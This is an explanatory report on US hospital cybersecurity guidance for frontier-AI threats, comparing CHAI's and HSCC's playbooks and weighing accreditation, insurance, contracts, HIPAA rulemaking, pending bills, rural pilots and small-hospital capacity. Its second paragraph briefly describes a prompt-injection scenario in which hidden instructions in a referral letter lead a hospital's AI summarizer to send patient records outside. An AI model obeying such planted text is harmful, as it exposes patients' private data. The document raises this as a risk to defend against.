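In August, CHAI promised "the sector's first practical, peer-developed guidance on frontier model cyber risk and readiness", PYMNTS reported. Most of that description also fits the HSCC's work. The HSCC formed an AI task group of 115 health care organizations in October 2024, 22 months before CHAI announced its work group. According to TechTarget, the task group divided its work into education, cyber operations and defense, governance, secure design, and AI from outside suppliers. About 46% of the HSCC's cybersecurity working group members treat patients directly, so its guidance also comes from hospitals' peers.

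Whether CHAI is first depends on what "frontier model cyber risk" covers. An attacker could hide instructions in a referral letter so that the AI tool a hospital uses to summarize letters sends patient records to an outside address. To prevent that, the hospital has to secure its own AI. But an attacker could also use a frontier model to break into the hospital's remote-login page, which would work just as well if the hospital had never bought an AI product. CHAI formed its work group mainly because of attackers who use AI.

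The HSCC's guides this year are almost entirely about a hospital's own AI. The April guide covers suppliers whose products contain AI and supply chains that ASPR calls "layered, often opaque". The task group also has a glossary that it intends to use as the basis for all its later guidance (Health Sector Coordinating Council, *Health Sector Publishes AI Cyber Third Party Guide*). The June guide helps organizations decide who is responsible for the security of the AI they use in clinics and offices (Health Sector Coordinating Council, *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance*, 2026). Both guides could make an AI-assisted attack somewhat harder, since a hospital that knows which suppliers can reach its network can close some of those connections. But neither explains what to do when an exploit appears within hours.

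CHAI's closest competitor would be the AI Cyber Operations and Defense Playbook, which the Health Sector Coordinating Council planned to publish in August. The council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) lists the playbook's aims, which include responding to incidents, recovering from them, and using AI to gather information about threats. The playbook would also set limits for predictive systems and for AI inside medical devices, which again concerns the hospital's own tools. The council wrote this plan five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the council would have had to expand it to deal with attackers who have such a model.

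The HSCC does not appear to have published the playbook by December 6. In October, ASPR listed only two HSCC guides for the year, but its list covered guidance on deploying AI and might have left out a document with a different purpose. A delay would be unsurprising, since the council originally scheduled its AI guidance for the first quarter of 2026 and did not publish the guide on suppliers until April.

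| Guidance | Status | Hospital's own AI | Attackers who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSCC guide on suppliers | April 2026 | Main subject | Some indirect help |
| HSCC governance guide | June 2026 | Main subject | Little |
| HSCC operations and defense playbook | Due in August 2026, apparently still unpublished | A large part of the plan | Incident response, recovery and threat information |
| CHAI's playbooks | Due by the end of 2026 | Probably a minor part | Main subject |

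Health-ISAC and Quest Diagnostics addressed the threat before CHAI did, in their May bulletin on Mythos. Singapore and New Zealand had published practical steps earlier still, though not specifically for hospitals. CHAI's claim is fair only in that it could publish the first full playbook by health organizations on attackers who use frontier models, if the HSCC doesn't publish one first.

Hospitals would benefit if the HSCC and CHAI gave consistent advice. If the HSCC recommended installing urgent patches within seven days and CHAI recommended two, a busy IT manager would probably choose seven. CHAI could refer readers to the HSCC's guides for securing hospitals' own AI and write only about what those guides don't cover. Coordination may be difficult this winter because Greg Garcia, who runs the HSCC's working group, retires on December 31, just as CHAI's documents are due.

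### Who could put pressure on hospitals

The HSCC's website had 13,302 visitors in the second quarter of 2026, but nobody knows how many of them changed anything at their hospitals. Hospitals are more likely to adopt voluntary guidance when someone who controls their money or reputation asks whether they follow it.

The Joint Commission could make hospitals follow the new playbooks. Most US hospitals hold its accreditation, which Medicare accepts in place of a routine government inspection. CHAI's governance playbooks already support the commission's AI certification, but that certification is voluntary, whereas few hospitals would risk losing their accreditation. If the commission added even three or four of CHAI's recommendations to its accreditation standards, thousands of hospitals would have to take them seriously. CHAI does not mention certification or accreditation on its page for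 the cybersecurity work group.

Accreditation inspectors, who usually visit about every three years, could check whether a hospital has rehearsed working on paper for several days, or whether nurses know whom to call before someone disconnects the laboratory system. They would be much less useful for checking patches, because a hospital could be up to date on the day of the visit and fall behind a month later.

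Cyber insurers typically ask hospitals about multifactor authentication and backups every year, and they can raise the price or refuse coverage if they dislike the answers. Because insurers pay for failures, they have good reason to drop questions that don't help predict losses. CHAI could give them a short list of its most important practices and ask which ones their claims data support. This would work only up to a point with small hospitals, since a 40-bed hospital might drop its insurance if the questionnaire is too demanding.

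Contracts work best as a way to influence suppliers. The HSCC has published model contract language for the security of medical devices, now in its second version. CHAI could write similar clauses for frontier AI, such as one requiring a supplier to report a serious flaw within a day and say when the patch will arrive. A health records company with hundreds of customers is unlikely to rewrite its contract for a hospital with 40 beds. But if Duke, Johns Hopkins and the other systems on CHAI's leadership council all used the same clause, the company might add it to its standard contract, and the small hospital would get it without negotiating.

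Lawsuits give hospitals a reason to follow CHAI's playbook, but also a reason not to adopt it formally if they doubt they can keep up with it. After a breach, patients often sue and argue that the hospital did not take reasonable care of their data. Their lawyers could use the playbook as evidence of what a careful hospital does, and a hospital that followed it could cite it in its defense. A hospital's lawyer might prefer having no written policy to having one that promises patches within two days when records show that they took nine. CHAI could reduce this problem by separating what it expects of everyone from what it recommends to organizations with more staff.

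Regulators can give credit as well as impose fines. Since 2021, US law has required HHS, when deciding on HIPAA penalties and audits, to consider whether an organization had "recognized security practices" in place for the previous 12 months. Practices from NIST can count, as can those developed through a joint program of HHS and the industry, such as the HSCC's *Health Industry Cybersecurity Practices*. A playbook would not qualify merely because CHAI, a private coalition, published it.

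CHAI could avoid this problem with little effort by listing the matching NIST or HSCC practice beside each of its recommendations. Following the playbook could then also give a hospital evidence to show HHS. CHAI would have to start soon, because a hospital that put the practices in place in January 2027 would not have a 12-month record until January 2028.

### CHAI and the health department

Formal recognition from HHS looks unlikely after federal officials attacked CHAI in 2025. Anderson defended CHAI by saying its work is voluntary, but that also means CHAI can't offer hospitals any official benefit for following its advice. The HSCC is in a better position because the government recognizes it, and ASPR pointed hospitals to its guides in an October article. The article did not mention CHAI, possibly because CHAI's cybersecurity playbooks did not exist yet.

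CHAI doesn't need the department's approval to be useful, because a CISO who trusts the people on the leadership council can adopt their advice without it. Federal support would matter more to small hospitals, which may never have dealt with CHAI and are more likely to hear about a document from a state hospital association or a government program. The HSCC, which has published some of its own guides with HHS, might be able to review the playbooks and publish the best parts the same way. CHAI would then have to share the credit, which may be a reason it prefers to be first.

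### The security rule and the bills in Congress

HIPAA's Security Rule is binding, but it leaves hospitals a lot of freedom in how they protect patient data. On January 6, 2025, HHS proposed a much stricter version. It would require multifactor authentication, encryption, network segmentation and an inventory of equipment, with few exceptions. Hospitals would have to install critical patches within 15 days and have written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours.

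The 15-day limit would help hospitals that patch slowly. Under the earlier assumptions of a one-day time to exploit and a 1-in-500 daily risk, patching in 15 days instead of 60 would cut the chance of compromise from 11% to less than 3%. The 40-bed hospital already patches in five days, so the limit would not help it, though other parts of the rule might.

No hospital has to meet these requirements yet. HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, but the federal government's new agenda lists it as a "long-term action" projected for July 2027, according to the law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) explains that such dates are only projections, but that the new one suggests HHS hasn't given up on the rule. Under the proposal, most requirements would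 apply about eight months after publication, so even if HHS keeps to its new schedule, hospitals would have until roughly March 2028, nearly two years after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

HHS may well need longer. *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reported in November that the department took almost six years to finish changes to HIPAA's separate Privacy Rule. At the same pace, the new Security Rule would arrive in December 2030. One slow rule is a poor basis for a forecast, and its completion shows that the department can still finish work on HIPAA. But CHAI's group shouldn't assume that a federal deadline will soon make hospitals read its playbooks.

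The EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic records software, wrote in *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) that the delay "buys time to get the rule right" but "isn't cost-free". In *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026), it also objected that HHS would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. HHS may have avoided names so that the rule wouldn't go out of date, which is reasonable when AI changes every few months. But a small hospital would still need someone to tell it which recommendations count, and CHAI could do that in a playbook that it revises regularly.

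Congress has moved a little faster. *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Senate passed the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act by unanimous consent around the beginning of October. The bill would require HHS to set minimum protections for private health care organizations, such as multifactor authentication, and to give rural providers guidance on preparing for attacks. The American Hospital Association supports the bill, partly because it includes grants. It wants to know whether the requirements would also apply to outside suppliers, which matters because so many stolen records come from them.

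The House had not yet passed the bill when Greig wrote on October 7, and its leaders did not respond to his questions. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and the bill will have to be reintroduced if it hasn't passed both chambers by then.

Democratic senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden want to go further. On September 17 they reintroduced the Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act, which would add yearly security tests, independent audits and higher penalties to a set of minimum standards, according to *Warner, Wyden Introduce Bill to Strengthen Health Care Cybersecurity* (Gatz, 2026). The bill would also give hospitals $1.3 billion, including $800 million for rural hospitals and those in underserved urban areas. Warner also supported the bill that passed the Senate, so he apparently doesn't see the two as alternatives.

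President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has been in effect since June 2. According to ASPR, the order makes it US policy to work with companies to protect public and private computer systems, and calls for extending security tools and services to critical infrastructure operators, including rural hospitals. ASPR mentions no new duties for hospitals.

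| Measure | Status | What hospitals would have to do | Money or other help |
|---|---|---|---|
| New HIPAA Security Rule | Proposed; final version projected for July 2027 | Adopt specific protections and meet patching deadlines | No grants |
| Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act | Passed the Senate; the House had not passed it by October 7 | Meet minimum standards | Grants and guidance |
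| Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act | Reintroduced in September | Meet minimum standards, test yearly and undergo audits | $1.3 billion |
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect since June 2 | Nothing new in ASPR's summary | Security tools and services |

Some states have acted without waiting for federal rules. Progressive Charlestown (2026), a local news site in Rhode Island, reports that New York has clear cybersecurity mandates for health care systems, while Rhode Island lacks strong requirements for its hospitals. Comparing attacks on hospitals in New York with attacks in similar states could eventually provide better evidence about the effects of binding rules than the current debate does.

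### Whether small hospitals can use the playbooks

Anderson wants the playbooks to reach small hospitals, and Arvay has promised to avoid costly advice. CHAI similarly designed its governance playbooks for health systems of any size or budget, according to HIT Consultant.

A small hospital may not have the staff time to carry out a recommendation, even one that costs no money. If CHAI's defensive playbook has 60 recommendations and each takes four hours, the full set will take 240 hours. If the two IT employees at the 40-bed hospital can spare three hours a week between them, they will need 80 weeks. Starting in January 2027, they would finish in July 2028, after several more generations of AI models. If CHAI marked the five most important recommendations, they could finish those in about seven weeks.

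CHAI could keep Arvay's promise more convincingly by listing the purchase price and hours of work beside each recommendation. Members of the work group could get these numbers by trying the steps at a few small hospitals and timing them. They should include the hours needed every month afterwards, since a tool that takes a day to install might need someone to read its alerts for as long as the hospital uses it.

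Hospitals can't always hire more staff. Christian Dameff, the physician who led the study of emergency departments near an attacked health system, told Digital Health Insights that some rural areas don't have enough people to do this work and that "there's just not enough money". A playbook can't fix either problem, but CHAI could tell small hospitals which tasks they can safely share with neighboring hospitals or give to an outside firm.

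The federal government is testing more direct help in South Carolina. On October 26, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and HHS launched Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot for rural hospitals (Geller, 2026, *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*). State agencies, including the South Carolina Law Enforcement Division, are taking part alongside local governments. Cisco, Microsoft, Zscaler and other technology companies provide their services for free.

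National cyber director Sean Cairncross said the companies will defend hospital networks, supply physical backup devices after an attack so that a hospital can keep providing critical care, and identify and replace dangerous old equipment (quoted in Starks, 2026, *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). Replacement could be the most valuable part, because CHAI can advise a hospital to isolate an old medical device that nobody can patch, but it can't buy the hospital a new one.

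The pilot should end in late April 2027. Starks reported that the national cyber director's office hadn't said what would happen afterwards, and that it had so far announced such partnerships only with Republican-led states. A hospital may therefore get a good monitoring service for six months and then have to buy it, find a replacement or go without. *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the organizers also plan to evaluate the tools for use across the country. That evaluation should include what each tool costs a hospital after the free period and how much staff time it takes.

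If CHAI publishes by the end of December, it will have almost four months left in the pilot to try its playbooks at hospitals like those it most worries about missing. Trying them at even five hospitals would be enough to find instructions that a two-person IT department can't follow. Neither the government nor CHAI appears to have announced a connection between the pilot and the playbooks.

Earlier free and discounted programs suggest that hospitals accept help, but slowly. In June 2024, Microsoft offered rural hospitals discounts of up to 75%, along with free assessments and staff training. It also offered some of them a free year of its most advanced security products. Google offered free advice and money for software migration. Three months later, fewer than a quarter of rural hospitals were using the White House program that included these offers, according to Nextgov's *Under a quarter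 of rural hospitals* (2024).

About 18 months after the launch, more than 700 rural hospitals were taking part in Microsoft's program, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *More Than 700 Rural Hospitals Join Microsoft Cybersecurity Initiative*. That is decent growth for a voluntary program, but it is only about a third of the roughly 2,000 rural hospitals in the US. Joining also doesn't by itself make a hospital safer. An assessment might find 80 weaknesses at the 40-bed hospital without providing anyone to fix them.

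Experts warned that the White House program didn't address flaws in suppliers' software or hospitals' need to hire people to monitor their systems, a reporter told Connecticut Public (2024). Project Lifeline 250 addresses more of the problem because it includes old equipment, but its six months of free services won't provide hospitals with permanent staff.

### Money and binding rules, or another document

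Many experts think the sector needs money and enforceable standards more than advice. *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts at the DEF CON security conference in August blamed hospitals' exposure to hackers on regulatory failures, lack of funding and industry consolidation. Warner said "voluntary standards are not enough".

The record partly supports those who want a stricter rule. Starks reported that health care organizations disclosed 804 large data breaches in 2025, which affected more than 140 million people. By then the HSCC had been publishing free guidance for years, and the existing Security Rule was in force throughout that period, but neither prevented those breaches. The present mixture of vague rules and voluntary advice has not worked well, though the figures can't show how much better a stricter rule would do.

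Money would probably help small hospitals the most. If 2,000 hospitals shared the $800 million in the Warner-Wyden bill equally, each would get $400,000, enough to pay one specialist for two or three years. A hospital that spends 15% of a $1 million yearly IT budget on security spends $150,000, so $400,000 is more than two and a half times that amount. But getting Congress to provide the money is difficult. The Biden administration requested the same total as the bill in its 2025 budget, including $800 million for high-need hospitals, but the adopted budget left these funds out, according to Progressive Charlestown.

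Some federal money reaches rural hospitals through other programs. South Dakota is getting $90 million for health technology and data protection, on top of more than $31 million in grants to 20 health systems, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *South Dakota gets $90M for rural health IT, cybersecurity*. It is unclear how much of the $90 million will go to security, and a state could easily spend most of it on new records software. CHAI could publish a one-page list of security purchases that suit such grants, with prices, so hospitals know what to ask for.

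Strict rules without funding could harm patients. A hospital that already struggles to pay its nurses might cut a clinic's hours to meet an audit requirement. It makes more sense to start with the companies whose failure would affect the most hospitals. After the attack on Change Healthcare, Lawfare suggested applying lessons from financial regulation to similar large intermediaries, but warned that this might be the wrong approach for other health care organizations. Stricter duties for suppliers would also protect a 40-bed hospital that can't inspect their networks itself, though it might pay somewhat higher prices.

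Guidance can still help, because money doesn't solve every delay. The Australian health agency that Dissanayake and colleagues studied had a multinational contractor, yet poor coordination and late information caused a large share of its overdue patches. A playbook that includes a ready-made agreement between IT staff and the wards on when to restart a server could save weeks at almost no cost.

Rules and playbooks also suit different parts of the problem. Multifactor authentication and offline backups will be worthwhile whatever the next AI model can do, so Congress or HHS can safely require them. Advice on how an AI agent should respond to an alarm may need changes within months, so it doesn't belong in a federal rule that takes years to revise. CHAI can publish that advice without waiting for the House or for July 2027.

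A grant that paid for a third IT employee would probably help the 40-bed hospital more than any playbook. The new employee would still have to decide what to do in the first week, and reading 37 HSCC publications would be a slow way to find out. An ordered list of five jobs from CHAI, with the hours each one takes, would be a good start.
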